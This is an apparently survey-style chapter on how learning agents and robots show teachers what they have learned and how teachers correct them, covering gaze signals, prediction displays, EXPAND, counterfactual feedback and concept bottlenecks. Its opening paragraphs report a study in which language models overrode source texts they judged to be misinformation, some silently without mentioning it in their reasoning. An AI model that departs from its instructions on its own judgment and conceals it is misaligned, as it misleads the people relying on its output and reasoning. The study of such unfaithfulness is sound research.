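*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that a model can produce convincing reasoning while failing to do its task. It examined cases in which language models were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but might override it. Claude Sonnet produced reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it, in 65.1% of cases overall and 96.7% of those about safety and social issues. In most of GPT-4o's failures, the reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful to its sources.

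Claude's reasoning contained evidence of what had happened. But someone who read it without the original instruction would see a responsible assessment of a doubtful source, and would not know that the task was to reproduce that source accurately. A teacher would need to compare the reasoning with the instruction and the result. GPT-4o's overrides were silent, so a teacher could detect them only by comparing the source with the result.

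A teacher can test a written reason much as they would test a saliency map. *Position* (2026), which argues for making language models more consistent with their own statements, describes changing the factors a model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose a household agent writes that it is going round the rug because the rug is wet. If it still goes round once the rug is dry, the wetness was not decisive. Crossing the dry rug would make the reason more credible, although the agent could be responding to colour if the rug became paler as it dried.

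Praising the agent for a sensible reason is risky until the teacher has run such a test. If the reason had little to do with the agent's choice, the praise may teach the agent to write sensible reasons without changing what it chooses. *Position* suggests using the test as a training objective, so that a model would have to act on the reasons it gives.

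## Showing the teacher what the agent has learned so far

Decision trees and written summaries take time to read, and in interactive learning the policy may change before the teacher finishes reading. An agent can instead signal what it has learned during the lesson. These signals have to be simple because the teacher is also watching the task and deciding what to do next.

### A glance before each action

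In Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game by Thomaz and Breazeal, players teach a simulated cook to bake a cake. The agent learns Q-values from the players' ratings. In one version, players can also click on an object, such as the bowl, and the agent then picks at random among the actions that involve it. Players who could give this guidance needed an average of 368 actions to teach the task, compared with 816 for players who could only give ratings.

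Thomaz and Breazeal made the agent look at objects before acting, to show players when guidance would help. The agent finds every action whose Q-value is within a set margin of the highest, and looks for one second at the object each of these actions involves. If the margin is 0.05 and the Q-values for picking up the bowl and the tray are 0.50 and 0.48, the agent looks at both. If the bowl's value later rises to 0.60, it looks only at the bowl. The gaze shows which objects the leading actions involve, and its length shows how many of these actions there are. It doesn't show what the agent would do with the objects, or why.

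Thomaz and Breazeal put the game online and compared players who saw this gaze with players who could guide an agent that did not look around. The agent never had more than five actions to choose from. Players who saw the gaze gave 48% of their guidance when the agent had three or more leading actions, compared with 36% for players who did not. They gave 79% when it had three or fewer, compared with 85%. Both figures include moments with exactly three leading actions, so the share of guidance given at moments with four or five was 21% with gaze and 15% without, and the share at moments with one or two was 52% with gaze and 64% without.

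Players who saw the agent's gaze matched their help more closely to its uncertainty, but they also had more time to do so. The agent without gaze always waited the same amount of time for guidance, while the agent with gaze took a second for each object it looked at. The longer pauses may explain some of the difference, so an agent that paused for as long while looking straight ahead would have made a better comparison. The experiment measured when players gave guidance but did not measure whether the agent learned faster as a result.

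Thomaz and Breazeal also tried a wider range of signals with Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons by pointing and speaking, then had it switch them all on. The robot's cameras sometimes missed a gesture, and its software sometimes misclassified their speech. For nine people, Leonardo looked at the button they pointed to and shrugged when it heard a name without detecting a gesture. For nine others, it looked straight ahead and answered only direct questions.

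In sessions with two or more errors, the task took 112 seconds on average with these signals and 293 seconds without them. In sessions with at most one error, it took 90 seconds with them and 82 without. The signals seem to have helped people repair errors, but to have made little difference when there were few or none. Like the alarm that Knox and colleagues added to Nexi, Leonardo's glance showed whether an observation had reached the robot. The groups were very small, though, and the signals may have affected how many errors people made. Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, likewise report that a robot called Junior used such signals to reduce errors in teaching.

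### Predicting the teacher's next move

When a person demonstrates a task, the agent is not acting, so the teacher cannot tell from its behaviour what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the agent predicts the teacher's next action and shows the prediction. For example, the teacher picks up an object to tidy away, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go, and the teacher then puts the object in the right bin.

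The robot assumes that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, θᵀφ(s, a), such as how near a bin is and whether its shape matches the object. It does not know the weights θ, so it keeps a belief b(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. It assumes that a teacher with weights θ would choose action a in state s with probability

p(a | s, θ) ∝ e^(βQ_θ(s, a)),

where Q_θ is the Q-value under those weights and a higher β means fewer mistakes. After each demonstration, the robot updates its belief:

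b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) · b(θ).

To predict the next action, it averages over this belief and takes the most probable action:

â = argmax_a ∫ p(a | s, θ) b(θ) dθ.

It then looks or moves towards ŝ, the state to which that action would most probably lead, at a speed of

v = v_max · p(ŝ | s, â) · ∫ p(â | s, θ) b(θ) dθ.

The robot moves more slowly when it is less confident. In the sorting task, the outcome of each action is certain, so the robot's speed depends only on the probability it assigns to the action.

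In the experiments, the teacher's rule was that objects in an inner ring go in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring go in the bin of the same shape. Suppose the robot considers only two rules, and gives a 90% probability to "always use the closest bin" and 10% to the teacher's actual rule. Under either rule, it assumes the teacher picks the correct bin 90% of the time and each of the other two bins 5% of the time.

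The teacher picks up a round object from the outer ring, and the closest bin is square. The robot gives the square bin a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, so it moves there at about 82% of full speed. When the teacher chooses the round bin, the probability of the closest-bin rule falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.09) = 1/3. For the next object of this kind, the robot moves to the correct bin at about 62% of full speed. An object from the inner ring would have taught it nothing, because both rules select the same bin. The teacher can see from the wrong prediction which kind of example the robot needs.

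Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated teachers, which knew how the robot updated its belief but not its initial belief or which features it used. The most sophisticated teacher assigned a probability to each kind of learner it might be teaching. With three features, the candidates were a complete learner, which used all three, and three learners that each lacked one. The teacher initially treated the complete learner as ten times as likely as each of the others. Suppose that, at some point in the lesson, a complete learner would predict wrongly one time in ten and a learner without shape six times in ten. Two wrong predictions would then shift the odds between them from ten to one in favour of the complete learner to 3.6 to one against it.

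Seeing the learner's predictions helped the simulated teachers choose better examples only when the learner had started with a wrong belief. When the learner lacked a feature, teachers who saw its predictions still could not teach it the task, but they knew how badly it was doing. Teachers who saw no predictions greatly overestimated how well it was doing. The simulated teachers' list of candidate learners always included the true one, but a human teacher might never think of the missing feature.

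### What the predictions changed

In their online study, Huang and colleagues asked 87 people to teach the sorting task to an animated character with as few examples as possible. The character moved to the bin it expected to be correct, announced its guess, and afterwards acknowledged any mistake. Some people taught a character with no initial preference among possible rules. Others taught one that initially strongly preferred the closest bin, or one that had no feature for shape and so could never learn the outer-ring rule.

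After each lesson, the teachers rated how well the character had learned each rule. Huang and colleagues subtracted the character's actual performance from these ratings to measure the error in each teacher's mental model, meaning the teacher's beliefs about what the agent perceives, knows and will do.

| Character | Effect of predictions on the teacher's mental model | Effect on the examples | Effect on the character's performance |
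|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | No change reported | No significant change |
| Strong preference for the closest bin | No significant change | More from the outer ring | Better |
| No feature for shape | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | More from the outer ring, and more in total | Worse |

Everyone taught first without predictions and then with them, because seeing predictions first would have revealed how the character learned. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, but it probably doesn't explain why the character without a shape feature did worse the second time.

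The extra examples from the outer ring are a likelier cause. Without a feature for shape, the character can only learn that the teacher sometimes doesn't choose the closest bin. Suppose it gives equal probability to "the closest bin" and "any of the three bins at random". After one example in a more distant bin, the probability of the closest-bin rule falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 1/3) ≈ 13%. The character then gets worse at sorting the inner ring, which it could have learned.

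The variable speed contributed little. When the character always moved at the same speed, people taught it about equally well with about as many examples. They tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule, perhaps because it always looked equally confident. But compared with people who saw the speed vary, they found it easier to decide when to stop teaching and were happier to teach it again.

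Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a PR2, a human-sized robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. They did not tell the 17 students who taught it what this meant. As before, each student taught the robot first without the signal and then with it. The robot started with a strong preference for the closest bin. Nine students realised that the gaze was related to the robot's idea of the sorting rule. The other eight thought that the robot was watching where the object came from or acknowledging the lesson, because looking at the bin straight ahead resembles a nod. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed.

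The nine gave more examples from the outer ring when the robot used gaze, and the robot learned better. The other eight showed neither change, but they too reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. The gaze seems to have made them more confident without improving their understanding. The nine may have been more attentive teachers in general, and Huang and colleagues treat the results only as trends because the study was so small. Telling people what the gaze means would be an easy improvement to test.

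### Revealing a missing feature without supplying it

Teachers could see from the predictions that the character could not learn the outer-ring rule, but they could not give it a feature for shape. More examples could not reduce its teaching risk, so either the teacher had to stop or someone had to add the feature.

The predictions also didn't show why the character was wrong. Early in the lesson, a learner with a strong preference for the closest bin makes the same mistakes as a learner that lacks the shape feature. The teacher can tell them apart only by giving more examples and seeing whether the predictions improve. That is a good reason to persist at first, and it may be why people spent longer teaching the character that lacked the shape feature. If a robot could ask for the missing feature by name, teachers wouldn't need to give those extra examples to find the problem.

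Such a prediction would at least reveal the aliasing at the doorways. After enough demonstrations, the robot would look left every day, even when the left doorway was closed. A teacher who noticed this could conclude that the robot's prediction did not depend on whatever distinguished the days when that doorway was open from the days when it was closed.

### Signals from behaviour and signals from displays

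Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit signals, which the teacher infers from the robot's ordinary behaviour during learning, from explicit signals, which designers add to convey what it has learned. A robot's questions can be implicit signals. If it asks the teacher to choose between two motions that pick up the same chair leg but carry it to different places, the teacher can infer that the robot has learned which leg to pick up but not where to put it. Another implicit signal is how strongly the robot's arm resists when the teacher pushes it to make a correction.

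These signals are a by-product of learning. They need no extra equipment, but efficient learning can make them scarcer. A robot that needs fewer corrections gives the teacher fewer chances to see what it has learned. If it updates its policy only after a batch of corrections, the teacher may not be able to tell which correction changed its behavior.

Implicit signals also change the feedback people give. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and corrected it by hand. Without correction, the arm's planned movements would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of 64 trials. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people withheld more of the necessary corrections from the less competent robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the more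 competent robot.

If a robot took the absence of a correction as approval, it would reinforce its mistakes just when they were most frequent. People may simply have grown tired of correcting the weaker robot, which was scripted to fail 48 times, compared with 16 for the stronger one. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but both robots followed a script, so the study can't show what either would have learned from the corrections.

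*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies 20 studies by how often the robot updated what it had learned and how often it would have appeared to do so. In some of the studies, scripted gaze and responses made robots seem to learn when they did not, and people exaggerated their demonstrations or adjusted their timing for no benefit. Gaze that isn't linked to the robot's learning is an unfaithful explanation, even if it looks natural. A robot can also seem not to learn when it does, for example if it updates at every step but the teacher notices nothing until the change in behaviour is large. The 20 studies came from a single reference list, so they show that these illusions occur but not how common they are.

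Explicit signals can use screens, augmented reality (which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room), lights, sound or touch. The choice depends partly on what the robot has to convey. Habibian and colleagues suggest pictures for detailed information such as a planned path, and vibration or pressure for brief alerts. They describe a robot arm with inflatable displays at its joints that swell where the robot is unsure how to move. In another study they review, people spotted faulty robot motions equally well on a screen and in augmented reality, but preferred augmented reality.

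Showing more information isn't always better. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested displays for people sharing control with a robot. Every display improved performance, and people rated visual signals above spoken ones. In the more ambiguous of the two tasks, a sparse visual display significantly increased trust. The participants were operating the robot rather than teaching it, but a teacher who has to watch, judge and respond probably has no more attention to spare than they did.

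### Teaching a robot to build a chair

Habibian and colleagues compared implicit and explicit signals in an experiment of their own. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a simple chair. The arm started with a partly trained policy, and people could stop it at any time and move it to the right position. It then retrained its policy to reduce the squared distance between its own waypoints, the positions it aimed for, and those people had shown it. Each person taught it in three conditions, in varying order:

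- They saw only the arm's movements.
- They also had a screen with a simulated arm and a coloured sphere at each waypoint.
- They wore an augmented reality headset that showed the waypoints in the room, and a wristband that squeezed when the robot was unsure.

The robot estimated its uncertainty by training several networks on the same data from different starting weights. If the standard deviation of their answers was below 0.45, the robot counted as confident and the sphere on the screen was green. Otherwise the sphere was red.

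People who saw only the arm's movements misjudged which chair leg it was trying to assemble in 35% of trials. One person "corrected" a reach for the left-most leg by moving the arm to the right-most one. Nobody misjudged the leg with either explicit display. The robot also learned to place the parts more accurately with the screen than without it, and more accurately still with the headset and wristband. But people gave the screen the highest preference ratings, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. Only the screen led to significantly more trust than movement alone, so neither trust nor preference reliably indicated which display produced the best-taught robot.

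The comparison between implicit and explicit signals may not be entirely fair. In the two explicit conditions, the robot's predicted waypoint was the average of several networks' outputs, and averaging can improve accuracy regardless of what the teacher does. Averaging cannot explain the difference between the screen and the headset, because both conditions used it. It also doesn't explain why people misjudged the robot's target only when they had no display.

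The networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose this robot learned to leave the room with the glass door from a teacher who always moved it to whichever doorway was open. The doorways are one metre to the left and right of the centre. All the networks receive the same sensor readings, so with enough examples they would all settle on the average position, 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. The sphere would be green and on the wall, 40 centimetres left of the centre. The teacher could see from its position that something was wrong, but its colour would suggest that the robot needed no help.

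### Teaching people what a robot needs

Several recent studies evaluate signals by the taught robot's performance as well as the teacher's opinion. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), four people demonstrated how to insert a pipette while a display showed whether the robot could carry out their movements. The display improved the robot's success overall, although one person's demonstrations tended to work well with or without it. With the display, people had slightly more to think about but felt a greater sense of accomplishment.

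Guidance can also help people who give ratings. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance improved both the teaching and the robot's learned policy for the skill people had practised. A control group did not improve significantly. For a second skill, teaching quality and the robot's performance matched less closely, possibly because several different policies earned the same total reward.

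These results don't show whether people learn anything that lasts after the signals are removed. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) proposes a way to test this for a robot that guides its teacher by requesting particular demonstrations. Researchers can compare the policies learned from a person's demonstrations before and after this guidance, then have the person teach a related task without it.

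Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) carried out a longer test of this kind in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. They started in simulation with four styles of demonstration, all of which completed the task. One style kept the path, grasp and timing consistent, and each of the others varied one of the three. The researchers trained policies on 30 demonstrations in a given style and measured how often the policies succeeded. Variation lowered the success rate by 70 percentage points on average.

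They then turned the best style into augmented reality cues. A tube showed where to move, coloured markers showed how to grasp the object, and a bar showed whether the movement was too fast. Ten novices gave 90 practice demonstrations with these cues, and ten others gave 90 without them. Afterwards everyone demonstrated without cues. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's demonstrations for each task and ran each policy ten times on a real robot.

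Policies from the people who had trained with cues succeeded more often than the other group's, by an average of 63 percentage points for handling blocks and by 55 points for a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the same people still led by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and by an average of 39 points with unfamiliar fruit. Both groups had practised equally, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

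The cues showed people what this type of learner needed, but not what a particular robot had learned. Experts had set the path, grasp and speed limits in advance for one robot and its workspace. Other learners may need a different style of teaching. For example, the peg-fitting robot in the study by Zisselman and colleagues learned more from people who had to feel their way than from people who went straight to the answer. And because the cues did not depend on the robot's predictions, they could not have shown a teacher that the robot lacked a feature.

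## Letting the teacher correct what the agent attends to

A teacher who discovers that the robot vacuum is reacting to the rug's darkness can correct it with ratings, but this is slow. If the teacher disapproves each time the robot turns back, the robot may learn to cross that rug but still avoid other dark ones. Several methods therefore let the teacher correct the representation as well as the behaviour. The teacher might mark the parts of the picture that matter, describe a situation in which turning back would have been right, or tell the robot to ignore the colour of rugs. The success of these methods depends largely on whether the teacher can point at or name what is wrong.

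### Marking the parts that matter

In *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) let teachers point because pointing requires less of the agent than words do. A driving teacher could say that the agent should brake because of a stop sign, but the agent would then need software that recognises stop signs. If the teacher draws a box around the sign, the agent can use the box without knowing what the sign is.

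Their method, EXPAND, combines these boxes with ratings and the task's own reward. In the fuller version by Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the loop has four steps:

1. After every four episodes, the agent shows the teacher a run of its latest policy.
2. The teacher rates actions in the run as good or bad and draws boxes around whatever mattered for the decision.
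3. The agent makes several copies of each rated image, with everything outside the boxes blurred to a different degree in each copy.
4. The agent trains on the originals and the copies, as well as on the rewards it has earned.

Training reduces two losses, which are numbers that measure how far the agent is from what the teacher wants. The first comes from the ratings. If the teacher approves of action a, the loss is Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a), where π(s) is the action the agent currently prefers. This is zero if the agent already prefers a. If the teacher disapproves of the action the agent prefers, the loss is

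Q(s, a) − (max Q(s, a′) − l),

where the maximum is over the other actions and l is a fixed margin. If the robot vacuum values turning back at 1 and crossing at −3, and l is 0.5, disapproval of turning back gives a loss of 1 − (−3 − 0.5) = 4.5. Training then moves the two values towards each other until the robot prefers to cross. The agent calculates this loss for the blurred copies too.

The second loss penalises the agent for changing its Q-values when only the unmarked parts of the picture have changed:

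L = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

Here fᵢ(s) is one of g blurred copies and |A| is the number of actions. If blurring an unmarked sofa changed the robot's two values from 1 and −3 to 0.6 and −2.8, this loss would be (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Guan and colleagues weight this loss a tenth as much as the first loss.

The teacher sees the agent's behaviour but not what it attends to. They don't need a saliency map to mark what should matter, but the feedback loop doesn't show them whether the agent has stopped attending to the wrong thing.

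Most of the tests simulated the teacher, using trained agents to supply the ratings and hand-written code to draw the boxes. EXPAND reached a nearly optimal policy in a taxi task and in Pong with 35% less experience and feedback. In the driving game Enduro, it needed 80,000 steps to score consistently above 60, compared with 120,000 for a version of TAMER that also learns from reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did about as well as training on ratings without boxes.

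The blurring had to be selective. When Guan and colleagues blurred whole images or cropped them at random, the agent learned no faster and sometimes did worse. They also tried the more direct approach of penalising the agent when its attention map differed from the teacher's boxes, but that agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

In a smaller test, people trained agents to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes. Software highlighted the cars and lanes and followed them from frame to frame, so the trainers only had to deselect what didn't matter. When they marked objects as well as giving ratings, they gave an average of 2,026 ratings, 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave with ratings alone. The agents trained with marked objects still learned considerably better, although each version was run only three times.

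However, a box cannot separate the properties of a single object. If the vacuum's teacher marks the rug, the picture still shows the rug's colour as well as its flatness. If the teacher leaves it unmarked, blurring softens the edges, but a plain black rug stays black. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati acknowledge that moving or recolouring irrelevant objects would be better, but is difficult even in simulation.

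### Supplying the case that would have been right

In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), the teacher can add a counterfactual to a bad rating. When the robot vacuum turns back at the rug, the teacher could name a better action ("Crossing would have been correct here") or a state that would have justified the action ("Turning back would have been correct at the top of the stairs"). As with EXPAND, the agent shows the teacher only its behaviour.

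TAMER normally learns to predict the teacher's rating of each action. The extended version trains on the original rating and on a positive rating for the counterfactual, and adds a third term to the loss:

max(0, cos(E(s, a), E(s_cf, a_cf)))

E is the network's internal description of a state and action, taken from its last hidden layer, and the subscript cf marks the counterfactual. The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the robot's descriptions of the rug and the stairs are 20 degrees apart, the term is 0.94, and training pushes them further apart. A robot that uses one feature for both "dark" and "dangerous" needs this separation to tell the rug from the stairs.

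Karalus and Lindner tested the method on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid, with a trained agent as the teacher. Both kinds of counterfactual sped up learning overall, mostly in the early stages. Suggesting better actions helped more than suggesting alternative states, which gave little benefit in some tasks. When they mixed random answers into the feedback, better actions still helped, but agents given alternative states struggled to match ordinary TAMER. There are far more possible states than actions, so a random state is less likely to be useful than a random action.

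To test whether extra examples alone explained the improvement, Karalus and Lindner ran a control condition in which the teacher added correct examples unrelated to the agent's mistake. These helped less than counterfactuals. But they also switched off the third term for the unrelated examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of example from the effect of pushing the descriptions apart.

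No people took part, and the researchers leave open how a person would describe an alternative state. They suggest that a teacher could drag objects around on a screen or that software could interpret a spoken sentence. Either way, the agent has to receive the alternative as its own inputs. That is easy in a grid world, but for a robot vacuum the words "top of the stairs" would have to be converted into sensor readings, so the teacher might do better to carry the robot there.

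### Removing the opponent from Pong

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on information only as quantities that people have named. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) build agents with two such stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER then converts the network to a decision tree.

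The agent can show a person the path through the decision tree that led to an action. In a skiing game, for example, it steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. The person can then remove an object, property, relation or action from the list, and the agent retrains without it. A policy behind a bottleneck cannot use an input that has been removed from the list, whereas blurring only discourages an agent from using an input.

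Delfosse and colleagues examined their Pong agent's tree and found that the agent compared its own paddle's height with its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, and the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

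The researchers tested this with a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the concept agents and ordinary deep networks had easily beaten the visible opponent, but they fell to the level of random play against the invisible one. Saliency maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could reasonably have thought that the agents were following the ball. In another version, the opponent stands still while the ball is coming towards the agent, so the opponent's height no longer reveals where the ball is.

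Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the concept agent's list and retrained it. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the correction, 14.6 for a person and −20.7 for random play. The original score had not revealed the problem, and removing the opponent did not lower it.

Such shortcuts do not seem to be limited to Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) changed other Atari games in ways that do not make them harder for people and concluded that agents consistently learn shortcuts.

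EXPAND would probably not have fixed this problem. In its Pong test, the simulated teacher marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, so none of the blurred copies hid the opponent. A human teacher could easily have drawn the same boxes, because the opponent's position matters when choosing where to aim. The decision tree was more useful because it showed how the agent used that position.

The researchers also corrected agents in other games by removing inputs they considered unimportant and, in some cases, adding rewards based on the named relations.

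| Game | Score before corrections | Score after corrections | Deep network's score | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | Removed the opponent |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | Removed speed and past positions, among other inputs |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | Removed distance and speed, among other inputs |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | Rewarded progress towards the captive joey |
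| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | Rewarded closeness to the flags and speed |

The fall in Boxing shows that people can remove something the agent needs. Added rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent only for being close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed.

How well these corrections work depends on what is on the list. The agents received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, although a network given noisier positions still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Objects and distances also don't capture the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in games such as Ms. Pac-Man. For a robot vacuum, removing "floor colour" would do little if "strength of reflected light" remained. The researchers, who knew how to read a decision tree, made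 the corrections themselves.

### Asking whether a change matters

Reading a list of inputs is difficult for someone without that training. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, have the robot find a likely cause of its failure and ask the user about it. If the robot vacuum turned back at the dark rug, the loop would go like this:

1. The robot shows its failed run, and the teacher demonstrates the right behaviour once by steering it across.
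2. Software edits the picture of the room and runs the robot's policy on each edited version until the robot behaves as the teacher did. Removing a chair makes no difference, but making the rug paler does.
3. The robot shows the teacher the run in which it crosses the pale rug, and asks whether the colour of the rug should matter.
4. If the teacher answers no, the software redraws the demonstration with the rug in every available colour, and the robot trains on all the copies.

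The search looks for the edit that changes the fewest visual concepts while satisfying

|aₜ(edited) − aₜ(teacher)| < ε at every step t,

where aₜ is the action at that step and ε is a small tolerance. The counterfactual pictures that Olson and colleagues made for Atari agents also show what would change an agent's action. Here the teacher's demonstration determines which change of behaviour to look for, and the teacher's answer goes into training. One demonstration can go a long way. In a simulated tabletop world with 81 colours, a teacher who dismisses colour turns one example into 81.

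The robot cannot answer the question in step 3 by itself, because the answer depends on what the user wants. Peng and colleagues give the example of a robot that can fetch a ceramic mug but fails with a glass one. Some users would want it to treat both as mugs. Others would consider the glass object a cup and want the robot to leave it alone when they ask for a mug.

They tested the method with 20 people on three simulated tasks. Participants tried to identify what had caused a robot's failure, such as a new colour or an unfamiliar object in the way. They were significantly more accurate in all three tasks when they saw the counterfactual run as well as the failure, and the improvement was greatest in the tabletop world, which had the most concepts to choose from. In a pilot, none of the five participants did better than chance at identifying the relevant concepts without such help.

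These participants saw the failure before the counterfactual, so looking at the problem a second time may also have helped them. A program supplied the demonstrations, whereas a user at home would have to give their own. Robots retrained with the more accurate answers performed better, but the researchers simulated this step by applying correct answers at the rate people had given them.

When the changed concept did matter to the assigned task, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore something important. A user also has to accept or dismiss a concept as a whole. They can tell the robot that colour doesn't matter, or that only blue is acceptable, but not that blue and green are acceptable and red is not.

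Someone must specify beforehand which concepts might vary, and the software needs an editor that can change them in the robot's input. In the experiments, the software tried every possible edit, which would be impractical in a cluttered living room.

### Checking the reward behind the behaviour

When two features always occur together in the teacher's runs, the runs cannot show which one the agent has learned to value. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The car could learn to stop for pedestrians or dogs, for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All of these rules fit the data, but a car that had learned the wrong one might not stop for a lone dog.

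In their method, the agent first learns a reward function from pairs of runs in which one is better than the other. It then shows a tester how much each feature contributes to the reward in a familiar situation. If the weight for dogs is close to zero when a pedestrian is walking two of them, the tester can see that something is wrong without having to imagine a stray dog. The tester can give the correct weights or choose the better of two explanations, each from a different candidate reward. The agent then updates its belief about the reward R:

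P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R),

where D is the set of ranked runs and C is the tester's feedback. P(C | R) is the same for every reward function that fits all the feedback, and zero for any that conflicts with it. The loop continues until the agent's explanations pass all the tests.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one complete and correct set of weights settles the matter. Choosing between explanations takes longer, but each choice rules out about half of the remaining reward functions, so it takes

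k = log₂(1/(1 − x))

choices to rule out a fraction x of them. Seven choices are enough for 99%. This result assumes that the explanations are random and that the tester always chooses correctly. A mistake could be costly, because a single wrong answer reduces the probability of the true reward to zero.

An explanation also has to show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, but a saliency map shows only how strongly the feature affects it. Mahmud and colleagues compared explanations with and without the direction of the effect in five small simulated tasks, where an oracle that knew the intended reward chose between them.

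| Task | Average reward with no explanations | With signed weights | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

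In the task with dogs, the agent did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them. More runs would not have solved the problem. For the simpler kind of reward function, accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked runs because additional runs contained the same combinations of features.

The tester doesn't have to foresee every new situation, but does have to judge whether a feature's weight is right. That may be easy when the feature is "dog" and hard when it is a number inside a neural network. *Tell me why* (2024) notes that the method is limited to features that people can understand.

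### Naming the feature before asking for a demonstration

People teaching by demonstration also leave things out. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at various distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature i two numbers, the weight θᵢ that the person places on it and the care βᵢ with which they demonstrate it. The probability of a demonstration τ is then

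P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the demonstration. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ makes the demonstrations equally likely, so they contain no information about how much the feature matters.

Their algorithm, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations. In advance, it has simulated demonstrators who attend to various sets of features, so it knows how much variation to expect in each case.
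2. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.
3. The robot finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation. If the observed variation in laptop distance is eight times as likely from demonstrators who ignore the laptop, and the two possibilities start out equal, the probability of neglect is 8/9.
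4. The robot tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests demonstrations that focus on it.
5. The robot learns a reward from both sets of demonstrations. It assumes high care for the named feature and low care for the others in the new set, and the reverse in the original set.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that left out one or two features, and it could request up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the features it had identified generally led to a better reward than asking about features chosen at random. The benefit was smaller when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because demonstrations that handled the other features well tended to keep the cup low anyway.

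Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed its current attempt, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues predicted that naming the feature would lead to a better learned reward, reduce the teacher's workload and be the most popular condition.

| Measure | No guidance | Robot's attempt | Named feature | Prediction supported? |
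|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 | No (p = 0.480) |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 | No (p = 0.616) |

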